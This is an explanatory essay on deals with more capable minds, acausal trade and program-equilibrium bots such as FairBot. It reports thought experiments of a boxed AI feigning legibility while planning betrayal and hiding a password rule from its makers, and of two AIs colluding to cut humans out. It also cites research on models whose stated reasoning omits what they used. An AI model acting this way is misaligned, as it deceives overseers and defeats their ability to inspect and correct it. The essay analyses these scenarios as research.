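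Other games give similar results. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted the data from many games. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012), by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, describes a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 shekels if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. The obvious request is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers it by one. About three-quarters of the players asked for 17, 18 or 19, which corresponds to one to three steps.

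These figures don't show the limit of people's reasoning, because someone who guesses 22 may be able to reason all the way to 0 but doubt that the others will. They do suggest that Omega would not have to think very far ahead to beat most people at rock-paper-scissors. But a deal with the past takes only about two steps of reasoning, which people can manage: the other party will already have what it wants, so it will have no reason to keep its side of the deal. People also need a way to tell a party that will keep its side from one that won't.

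People are not very good at predicting even each other. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined studies in which more than 24,000 participants judged whether someone was lying, without special equipment or training. The participants were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so they were about 1.15 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie.

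By the earlier inequality for how much sensitivity a deal needs, that ratio would support deals in which the later party gives up no more than about 13% of its gain. Even this is generous, because it assumes that people were responding to the lie itself and not to unrelated traits that liars happened to share. The speakers were also human, so the judges were dealing with a familiar kind of mind. A far more capable mind that can choose every word for its effect might bring the ratio down to 1 or below.

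### The hitchhiker with the roles reversed

Parfit's hitchhiker is a much harder case for the driver if the hitchhiker is Omega. Omega, stranded in the desert, promises a human driver $500 on arrival for a lift that costs the driver $5 in fuel. The driver cannot read Omega's intentions and puts the chance that it is honest at 10%. On that estimate, the driver gains an average of 0.1 × $500 − $5 = $45 by giving the lift, and would still gain on average at any chance above 1%.

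When they reach the city, Omega considers whether to pay. A cheating Omega would have made the same promise, and the driver would have accepted it at the same 10%. Refusing to pay therefore saves Omega $500 and could not have lost it the lift. If the lift was worth $1,000,000 to Omega, it would have had a reason to pay if its honesty had made the driver even 0.05 percentage points more likely to stop, but its honesty didn't make that much difference.

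The driver is betting on how often such passengers pay. It gains $45 per ride on average if 10% of them pay because they dislike breaking promises, and loses $5 per ride if they are all selfish.

A successful bet can also undermine itself. Drivers who accept anyone with a 1% chance of paying attract cheats. As more cheats ask for lifts, the share of honest passengers falls, and once it drops below 1%, drivers should refuse everybody, including the passengers who would have paid.

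Yudkowsky and Soares compare dealing with a far more capable mind to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should buy only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. Salesmen who can tell which buyers know nothing about cars will show those buyers the broken ones. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would be like a salesman who is honest only with mechanics. People who are poor judges of it could then take no reassurance from its record of dealing fairly with good judges.

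### The AI in the box

Soares's boxed paperclip AI cheats its makers for the same reason that Omega cheats the driver. An obvious reply is that sensible makers would then leave it boxed, so a clever AI should find a way to prove that it is honest.

Soares agrees that the AI has a strong incentive to be legible, meaning its makers could look inside it and see what it will do. But it has an even stronger incentive to seem legible while planning to cheat, since cheating successfully would get it the whole universe instead of half. A traitor could also make any argument that the makers cannot check. The AI could offer them tools for examining its mind, but they would have to trust the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI not clever enough to deceive its makers may be wrong about what it will later become.

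Understanding most of the AI's mind might not be enough. In Soares's example, the humans who built the AI have examined nearly all of its mind, and everything they have seen suggests that it keeps its bargains. In a part they could not read, the AI has hidden a password, "potato", and a rule to cooperate only with those who can find it. Much later it meets an alien superintelligence, which reads the whole mind and says "potato". The AI cooperates with the alien and cheats the humans, so it can still trade with capable partners and also gets the humans' half of the universe.

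The trick works only if the AI has enough control over its own mind to hide such a rule. Hiding parts of its mind may also scare away other trading partners who cannot read them. Soares says he does not know how much obscurity would serve the AI best, but he thinks the gain from cheating careless species would probably outweigh the loss of some other trades.

Soares accepts that people who inspected the code of many possible AIs would release the friendly ones more often than the hostile ones. But this is a comparison between different AIs, like the example of the two laboratories. An AI deciding whether to keep its side of the deal holds its own code fixed and considers whether its makers would have kept it in the box if that particular code led to betrayal. Being good at picking out friendly AIs gives the makers no leverage over a hostile one they released by mistake.

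If we hold the code fixed, we face Schwarz's complaint again, because we are supposing that a fixed procedure gives a different output. We can understand the question well enough when the makers plainly never looked at the relevant part of the code, but what the answer should be is much less clear when they understood some of it.

#### If the makers could read it

Even if the makers overcome all this and can see whether the AI will keep a bargain, they must also be able to tell what share it is offering, or it will offer very little. They must also specify what they want done with their share, in terms that the AI's planning can use. Soares imagines makers who want only diamonds, and even they would have to define a diamond far more precisely than an English phrase does.

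Another laboratory's AI might also offer an AI better terms than its makers do. A reader of Soares's essay gave an example in which the first AI wants paperclips and the next one, which less careful people will release, wants staples. The first AI's makers offer it half the universe. The second AI would get almost nothing from that deal, so it can promise the first AI three-quarters of the universe for staying in the box. The second AI would then get the remaining quarter, and the humans would get nothing. The two AIs can make this deal because each can predict the other, while the humans can predict neither.

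Soares also thinks that makers who could read the AI this well would not need to bargain. It is harder to recognize an AI that will benefit them because of a deal than one that will simply benefit them, so they could build the second kind instead. Alternatively, they could keep the paperclip AI in storage unless it designed a friendly successor that would spend only 0.1% of the universe on paperclips, and try another AI if it refused. This is the ultimatum game again, with the humans making the offer, and the same reader doubts that they could get such favorable terms, because every AI they might create would have a reason to hold out for a better share.

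### Would one star system be cheap enough?

People who hope for mercy from a powerful AI often have in mind something much smaller than half the universe, such as a single star system, which Soares's essay puts at about 10^-24 of the resources within reach. By the earlier inequality, the AI would then have a reason to give that up if its makers were more likely to release it as an honest AI than as a cheat by only about one part in 10^24. It seems that no AI could rule out a difference that small.

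Soares thinks a superintelligence could be confident that its makers were only guessing, with no more than a 10^-24 chance of being wrong. That is about the chance of getting heads on 80 coin tosses in a row, though he gives the rougher figure of 75. An AI that began with even odds would need about 80 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if its makers had only been guessing. It could scan their brains and note that they never found the password. Soares admits that humans have a better than 10^-24 chance of reading an AI correctly, but he expects that doing so would leave traces. If the AI finds that they looked in the wrong place, it can be confident that they were guessing.

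The weak point is the assumption that the observations are independent. If there is one chance in a billion that the AI's records of its makers are forged, a thousand observations drawn from those records cannot bring its doubt below about one in a billion, which is a million billion times more than 10^-24. A superintelligence might be able to rule out every such shared source of error, but Soares gives no argument that it could and presents the claim as a guess.

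But he may not need so much certainty. Doubt gives the AI a reason to keep the deal only if, in the cases it cannot rule out, the makers were more likely to release an honest AI than a cheating one, and the reverse might be true. Another reader argued similarly that human decisions would have some effect on an AI that sees a logical connection between its own choices and almost everything else, but that nobody could say in which direction. If keeping the deal means giving up 10^-24, the AI's choice could depend on an imbalance too small for any human to estimate.

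#### The replies to Soares

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts Soares's argument that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe. But he objects that Soares spends much of the essay on whether humans could get half the universe, when the people he is answering mostly hope for very little. Greenblatt thinks it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers', would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the wishes of people now alive. Even a trillionth is a trillion times Soares's star system. Greenblatt does not find this especially comforting, because the AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict or in a race against other AIs.

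Most of the disagreement is about who would reward the AI. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a direct reply to Soares, relies on humans who survived elsewhere and can reward AIs for sparing the Earth. Other readers suggested that the reward could come from branches of a quantum multiverse where humanity had built a friendly AI. Soares replied that such humans would struggle to work out which of many possible AIs had killed their counterparts and what it wanted, and that trading might use up as many resources as it gained. He allowed that they might buy an asteroid here and there. If these proposals work, it is because the humans offering the reward have their own superintelligence to predict the AI. The proposals do not show that the people who released the AI could have held it to a bargain.

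An AI might also give up a star system because it hardly needs one more. Soares concedes that a small gift would be more likely if each additional star were worth less to the AI than the one before. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that an AI is unlikely to value stars this way. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, so the AIs that companies keep are those that go on working. The essay's example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software that had failed to start, and it looked for another way to finish the task. That o1 persisted on one assigned task tells us little about how much a superintelligence would want its last star.

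### Reading today's AIs, and paying them

People can read a little of what a current AI will do next from its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picked a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it, and that changing this internal choice could change the line. What a model writes about its reasoning is less dependable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes tests in which questions contained hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time. These are older models, but reading a choice a few words ahead is very far from predicting what a much more capable successor will do with a galaxy. Recent proposals for deals with AIs avoid the need for such predictions by having the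 humans pay after the AI has done its part. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests offering payment to AIs that secretly work against their developers, in return for admitting it or doing useful work. The AI must then judge whether the humans will pay, based on their reputation, their past honesty and any legal commitments.

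## Can a proof, a resemblance or a shared norm replace the simulation?

In the LessWrong discussion under Steiner's post, one reply to the sceptic was that an earlier party only needs to prove a fact about a later party's decision theory, not simulate that party. People often prove things about procedures they could never carry out. For example, anyone can show that a program that doubles its input will output an even number, even when the input is too long to write down.

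The sceptic answered that such a proof shows only what an agent will do if it uses theory X. The earlier party also needs to know whether the agent does use theory X, which is a fact about a particular mind and can't be established by reasoning about the theory. For example, FDT recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but the driver can't infer from this that the passenger follows FDT.

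A participant in another LessWrong discussion gave an example where the second claim is easy to support. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would never take a bribe to lose a match. We can be sure of this without simulating it, because we know its training rewarded only winning the current game. The participant added that an agent's goals could include keeping promises, in which case knowing its goals would be enough to trust it. Another participant replied that nobody has yet built a general agent whose goals are known and whose design reliably preserves them.

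### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a setting where both claims can be checked, because the players are computer programs that read each other's source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers who each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Each submits a program that reads the other's and then either shares the space (cooperates) or withholds it (defects).

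Suppose both programmers submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". Both programs then cooperate. If one programmer alone switches to anything else, the other program defects and the one who switched does worse, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The programmers don't need a new decision theory, since even a follower of CDT would submit this program, knowing that the other program will read it and respond.

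Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs like these can support any outcome of a game that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. In one equilibrium, the first program always cooperates and the second defects 40% of the time, so the first averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first programmer accepts this because any other program would earn at most 1. Reading each other's code can protect both players from betrayal, but it doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

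Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect. A human and a far more capable mind could never pass this test.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It searches for the proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

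Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. The logician and AI researcher Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. He reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

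The proof, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, is five lines long. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, and if B has a proof, then A is true. This is just how the two programs work.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true. This follows from line 1.
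3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
4. If "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true. This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. "A and B" is true. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns statements of the form "if P has a proof, then P is true". It shows that even a sound set of axioms can prove such a statement only when it can also prove P itself. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, Peano Arithmetic would then prove a false statement.

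The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The axioms can then also prove that S has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, then P is true, so P is true. We have shown that if S has a proof, then P is true. This is S itself, so we have proved S, and since S has a proof, P follows.

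Line 4 is provable here because the programs make it true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that if a proof of cooperation exists, the program's condition is satisfied and it cooperates. The result reverses if the program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Against a copy of itself, a proof of defection would cause defection, so by Löb's theorem both copies defect, even though this program sounds more generous than FairBot.

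Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that surprises like these show that even the outcomes of single games between transparent players are still poorly understood. Their argument applies to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. A person with only a rough idea of how another mind decides could therefore easily predict the opposite of what it will do.

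### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, including CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. They joke that a person with a cold is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

Their next program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

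PrudentBot runs its second test in Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, and ruling out such a proof requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove.

CooperateBot is a program version of Soares's cooperate-rock. Better reasoning by the other party does not help someone in the rock's position. PrudentBot, for example, defects against CooperateBot because it reasons well.

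### Proofs of limited length

The programs in the 2014 paper may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limited FairBot to proofs with fewer than k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs. Once k is large enough, two limited FairBots still cooperate.

Critch's result covers pairs of quite different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must search through longer proofs when the other's code is longer. With an efficient proof system, the extra proof length allowed needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since used the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind.

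Even a short enough proof can be hard to find, because a program that tries every possible text faces many times more candidates with each extra character. Barasz and colleagues concede that even the limited versions might need impossibly long computations. They also show that weaker reasoners miss deals, since any program in their family that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some slower, more complicated variant of FairBot. Other programs avoid the search by running their opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes this approach as less brittle than Tennenholtz's.

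Critch also uses FairBot to challenge CDT, with an example in which two FairBots in separate rooms print their decisions at the same moment. What the second prints cannot affect what the first prints, so CDT would have the second print "defect" and collect the larger payoff. But the first FairBot cooperates only after proving that the second will, so no program could defect against a cooperating FairBot. The second benefits because of its code, which the first read before either had decided. In a deal with the past, the earlier party would likewise have to read the later one's code.

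### What proof requires, and why people lack it

Proof easily satisfies the sensitivity requirement. An earlier party that trusts only when it has a sound proof never trusts a cheat, so t0, the chance that it trusts a cheat, is zero. The later party then does better by being honest whenever t1, the chance that the earlier party trusts an honest party, is above zero and the later party gains more from the deal than it gives up. Even an examiner who finds a proof for only 1 honest party in 100 gives the later party a reason to be honest.

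For this to work, the earlier party needs a complete copy of the later party's code and some assurance that the same code will be running when it is time to keep the deal. It also has to understand the code well enough to prove something about it. Critch calls access to source code "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Barasz and colleagues say that people's ability to read each other is only very slightly analogous to their setup, and they list the perfectly reliable exchange of code among its most artificial features.

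A person dealing with a future mind cannot read its code, because the code does not exist yet. If the mind is in a distant galaxy, nobody can deliver its code or confirm that a copy is genuine. The makers of Soares's boxed AI have the whole program but cannot understand it. A future mind might learn nearly everything about the people who trusted it, but its honesty gains it nothing unless those people could read its code.

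Partial knowledge of a partner might still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program sees only a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. If that belief is the same whichever program the opponent is, the game becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect. In their experiments, more informative beliefs made more cooperation possible. Knowing only which family of AI models a partner belongs to would not be enough, because an honest member and a cheat from the same family would produce the same belief.

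### Cooperation between copies

A person who cannot read another mind might still have a similar one. In an example from Carlsmith, somebody copies an AI that wants money only for itself, moves the copy far away, and gives both exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Since the program is deterministic, the two always choose alike, so each gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Carlsmith points out that either could make a message appear on the other's distant whiteboard by writing it on its own.

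CDT recommends taking the $1,000, because neither player's choice affects the other's. EDT and FDT recommend sending the money, as *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains. The idea that similar players should cooperate is older than both theories' modern forms. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational can cooperate. A later writer compared them to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

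The copies don't have to be perfect. Let q1 be the chance that the other party sends the money if this one does, and q0 the chance that it sends the money if this one doesn't. The average results are:

- Send the money: q1 × $1,000,000
- Take the $1,000: q0 × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Sending is better if q1 exceeds q0 by more than 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that even two parties with different goals, such as building utopias and making paperclips, could have reason to cooperate if their choices were closely enough linked.

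Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies the idea to civilizations across the universe or multiverse. It starts from the suggestion in modern physics that the universe is vast, or one of many, so there are probably other civilizations that reason as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. Oesterheld argues that everyone involved should pursue the same weighted combination of all the participants' goals, and that we can get at least weak evidence about what those goals are.

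As with the copies, nobody in this scheme has to check what anyone else did. A civilization may help another that can never help it in return, because doing so makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the first.

### How much does a person resemble a far more capable mind?

Two agents can agree that similar agents should cooperate without being similar themselves. One reader in a discussion of Oesterheld's idea doubted that accepting superrationality is enough to link people's choices, because probably only a small fraction of those who accept it decide in a similar enough way, and even a person's past self is an imperfect match. Another reader pointed out that the choices of a CDT agent and an EDT agent can't be linked in a prisoner's dilemma, because once told of a link, the CDT agent defects and the EDT agent cooperates.

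The two parties to a deal with the past also face different choices, and the later one usually knows what the earlier one did. Carlsmith notes that a light signaling that the other copy has already chosen is far more likely to affect a copy's decision than a hat of a different color. Under EDT, a later party that knows it was trusted is like Schwarz's prisoner who has read the transcript. Its own choice gives it no further evidence about the human's choice, so q1 and q0 are equal from its point of view.

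An updateless agent ignores the light, but it still has to ask whether the human's trust depended on the kind of reasoning it is now doing. A single shared step could link Soares's two calculations, so one might also link a human and a superintelligence. The most obvious step they share is the thought that a party which already has its payment gains nothing by returning the favor. If both act on that thought, the AI would cheat and the human would refuse to trust it, so their choices would be linked but no deal would result.

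Resemblance therefore meets the sensitivity requirement between exact copies, and perhaps between people who think very much alike. Nobody has measured how far it extends between people and advanced AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation lists a piece entitled "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?", but the center no longer counts the subject among its priorities. The extent of the resemblance matters less when the favor requires little sacrifice, because a weaker link is then enough. But a person would still need some reason to think that the link exists and favors repayment.

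Oesterheld's scheme could produce the same result in a different way. A powerful AI might be kind to its makers because its choice is linked to those of still more powerful minds, which might then be kind to it. The makers would benefit, but they would not have bargained for it, since nothing they did or predicted would have made a difference.

### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues against the usual picture of acausal trade, in which two civilizations endlessly simulate each other simulating each other. Critch thinks written arguments would do the same job with far less computation, because an argument can refer to itself without an infinite regress.

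Critch points to a result called Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "everyone keeps to the norm". Suppose all the parties keep to the norm if they can prove the sentence "if x has a proof, then x is true". Call that sentence T. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If x is true, T is true, as a matter of plain logic.
2. So if x has a proof, T has a proof.
3. If T has a proof, x is true, because that is the rule the parties follow.
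4. So if x has a proof, x is true. This is T itself.
5. Line 4 has just proved T, so T has a proof.
6. By the rule in line 3, x is true, and everyone keeps to the norm.

Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this when they ask what everyone could agree to after reflection. He argues that working out what a great many civilizations would value or tolerate is more efficient than bargaining with one distant partner at a time. His best guess is that they would respect boundaries such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, for example, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

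The six lines show that parties who follow the rule will keep to the norm, but not that any particular mind follows the rule, so the sceptic's objection about theory X applies again. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms, and says that the norms are not a solution to the dangers of AI.

Wei Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms. Each might instead work out its ultimate values, write them down as a utility function (a score for every possible outcome) and merge it with everyone else's. Dai also thought that human civilization was at high risk from AI and probably typical in that. Much of the population might therefore be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would make its norms even harder to guess.

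Critch replied that merging needs rules of its own. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to one party and 0 to the other, while a second outcome is worth 4 to each. Adding the scores favors the first outcome, by 10 to 8, but multiplying them favors the second, by 16 to 0. A party might also exaggerate its preferences before the merger to get a larger share. Critch concludes that the parties need some understanding about boundaries before they can merge. This is a good answer to the first objection, but it doesn't answer the second, because parties that need rules for dealing with each other may agree on rules that ignore anyone too weak to take part.

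A later reviewer of the essay similarly objected that a mind with little to fear from others has less reason to be considerate, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count among the "others" whom the norms protect. The reviewer also noted that distant civilizations might share norms we could never guess, such as a ban on logarithmic spirals. Finally, the reviewer doubted that proofs about simple programs would extend to realistic cases.

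If a person trusts a later AI because they have concluded that advanced minds in general keep promises, they would have trusted an AI that was going to cheat for the same reason, so their trust gives the AI no reason to repay them. They are betting on how such minds usually behave, based on a philosophical argument rather than statistics. The norm could still matter in the exceptional case that Soares allows, where other parties would punish the AI for mistreating a human who trusted it blindly. The AI's reason to repay would then come from how those parties respond to its conduct, and the human's guess would contribute nothing to it.

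### Partners who exist only in the reasoner's head

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a series of posts on acausal trade, expected to find subtle theoretical problems but concluded that most of the difficulties were practical. An acausal trader can only imagine the agents it deals with, so it has to guess which agents exist, what they want, how they make decisions and what they consider a fair division of the gains. Some may have goals that leave no room for trade, and others may have makers who designed them not to trade in this way.

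These problems compound. Armstrong describes a "double decrease", in which a smaller network has fewer contributors and each contributes less because it has less to gain. Suppose each member gives one unit for each of the other members. A network of 100 members then produces 9,900 units and one of 50 produces 2,450, so losing half of the members removes about three-quarters of the trade.

Armstrong grants that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. That would help a mind that could spread its efforts over all of them without needing any particular one to respond, but not a person who wants a specific future AI to repay a specific favor. That person has to be right about one partner, and will imagine it keeping its promise whether or not it really does.

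## What happens when each party simulates the other?

In a speculative 2018 blog post, the writer Scott Alexander described how two parties that could simulate each other perfectly might strike a deal. Heinen (2022) criticized the post in *Universes Out of Sync*.

Alexander's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two players in separate rooms. They cannot talk, but each has a computer with an exact model of the other's brain. The first player runs her model, sees that the second plans to defect, and decides to defect as well. He sees this in his model, so both are heading for an outcome that neither wants. She then thinks that she will cooperate if he will, and that he should think "I agree" if he accepts. This thought appears in his model of her. He thinks "I agree", which appears in her model of him. Each has now seen the other accept, so both cooperate.

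Neither player has to trust the other, because each can see in advance what the other will do. Alexander imagines superintelligences in separate universes making deals this way and merging their goals. One might join only if the others had been kind to the people who built it, so the bargain would cover past actions.

Mutual simulation is difficult because each model must contain the other. The second player's decision depends on what his computer shows him, so the first player's model of him must include his computer as well as his brain. His computer is running a model of her, which includes her computer, which is running a model of him, and so on without end.

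If each player simulates every step of the other's reasoning, each must take more steps than the other, because neither can finish until their own simulation has finished. This is impossible in a finite number of steps, so at least one player has to stop simulating and decide in some other way, however fast their computers are.

A deal with the past can avoid this regress. The earlier party has to work out what the later one would do if trusted, but the later party usually knows what the earlier one did and doesn't need to simulate it. Oesterheld makes a similar point about programs in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). If one player first submits a program that runs the other's program and copies its choice, the other player's best reply is a program that cooperates. If both players submit copying programs, the programs run each other in an endless loop.

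### Limits on mutual prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven described a similar problem in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a person whose strongest wish is not to be predicted. If this person has the same information and computing power as the predictor, they can work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human behavior is unpredictable even if everything people do has a cause.

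In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed both sides have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the person's reasoning, including the person's attempt to work out the prediction. For any given person, there may be a predictor fast enough to finish, and for any given predictor, there may be a person fast enough to out-compute it, but it doesn't follow that both could finish in the same contest.

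Scriven's argument doesn't stop a much faster party from predicting a slower one. Omega can predict a human, but this doesn't help a human who has to act before Omega does. The argument also requires an agent that does the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, and a selfish later party isn't such an agent. It cheats if the earlier party expects it to be honest, but if the earlier party expects it to cheat, there is no deal, so it can't prove the forecast wrong.

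In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both be infallible predictors of each other, however fast they are. The theorem applies whenever each device can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose we ask the first device whether the second will answer "yes", and ask the second whether the first will answer "no". If the first answers "yes" and is right, the second answers "yes". If the second is also right, the first answers "no", which contradicts its answer of "yes". A first answer of "no" leads to a contradiction in the same way, so at least one of the devices must be wrong.

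The theorem allows one device to predict the other without error, and it allows two parties to predict each other correctly in a particular deal. The contradiction arises because one device is set to match the other while the other is set to differ from it. By contrast, two FairBots that cooperate by proof are both set to match.

Wolpert and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb's problem mixes up two games. In one, the predictor's method fixes how likely each forecast is for each choice, so taking one box is best if the predictor is accurate enough. In the other, the person chooses independently of the forecast and always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Each game has a clear answer, but nobody can play both at once, because a forecast can't reliably match whatever the person chooses if the choice is independent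 of it.

Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, though it affects which choice is best in the first game. The order of events is also irrelevant, because the same two games arise if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. This supports the view that the past has no special status in such deals. A human who would trust every AI equally is playing the second game with each one, so a selfish AI does best by cheating.

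But separating the two games does not settle the dispute between CDT and FDT. The analysis uses only two variables, the choice and the forecast. Under FDT, both depend on a third variable, the decision procedure, and the dispute is about whether an agent should choose as if it were setting that procedure.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that a reliable predictor would have to contain another copy of the person. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes could base their choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. To predict every such choice, the predictor would need to know almost everything about them. If Aaronson is right, the sceptic's claim that prediction requires simulation is true of extremely reliable predictors. But many deals need much less accuracy, and a later party that wants to be trusted can make itself easier to predict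 by deciding for simple reasons.

### Stopping the regress at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple way to stop the regress. The paper's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs play each other, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The program one level up then cooperates in response, and so does each program above it, back to the real players. Two such programs therefore always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 levels, counting the real program at the top, and exceeds 100 levels about 0.6% of the time.

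Would a player gain by submitting something less cooperative? In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld describes to Filan, each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Suppose a player's program cooperates with probability p against an ε-grounded FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the player's average winnings are:

(1 − p) × $1 + [ε + (1 − ε)p] × $3

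With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects wins $1.15 and one that always cooperates wins $3. Cooperating is best when ε is below two-thirds.

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, this one doesn't need an exact copy of itself as a partner. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it also cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs. In a simplified version that Oesterheld explains to Filan, the proof-based program can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation also works on programs that are too opaque to prove much about, such as large neural networks. The drawback is that a smaller ε means a longer chain of programs that do nothing except call each other.

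The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it would cooperate with a human who trusted it blindly. A selfish designer would prefer a program that exploits such humans, but Oesterheld warns that this can backfire. A clever opponent might randomly submit either a program that always cooperates or one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first would then lose the second's cooperation. Soares gives the same reason for sometimes cooperating with a rock.

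#### What simulating programs can sustain

With three players, each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the tenth level alone would contain more than 600 simulations on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, is not always enough, because a program can't tell whether an opponent that defects is cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

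Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, which it uses to determine how many levels of simulation remain. Each program can then simulate all the others at every remaining level. They proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

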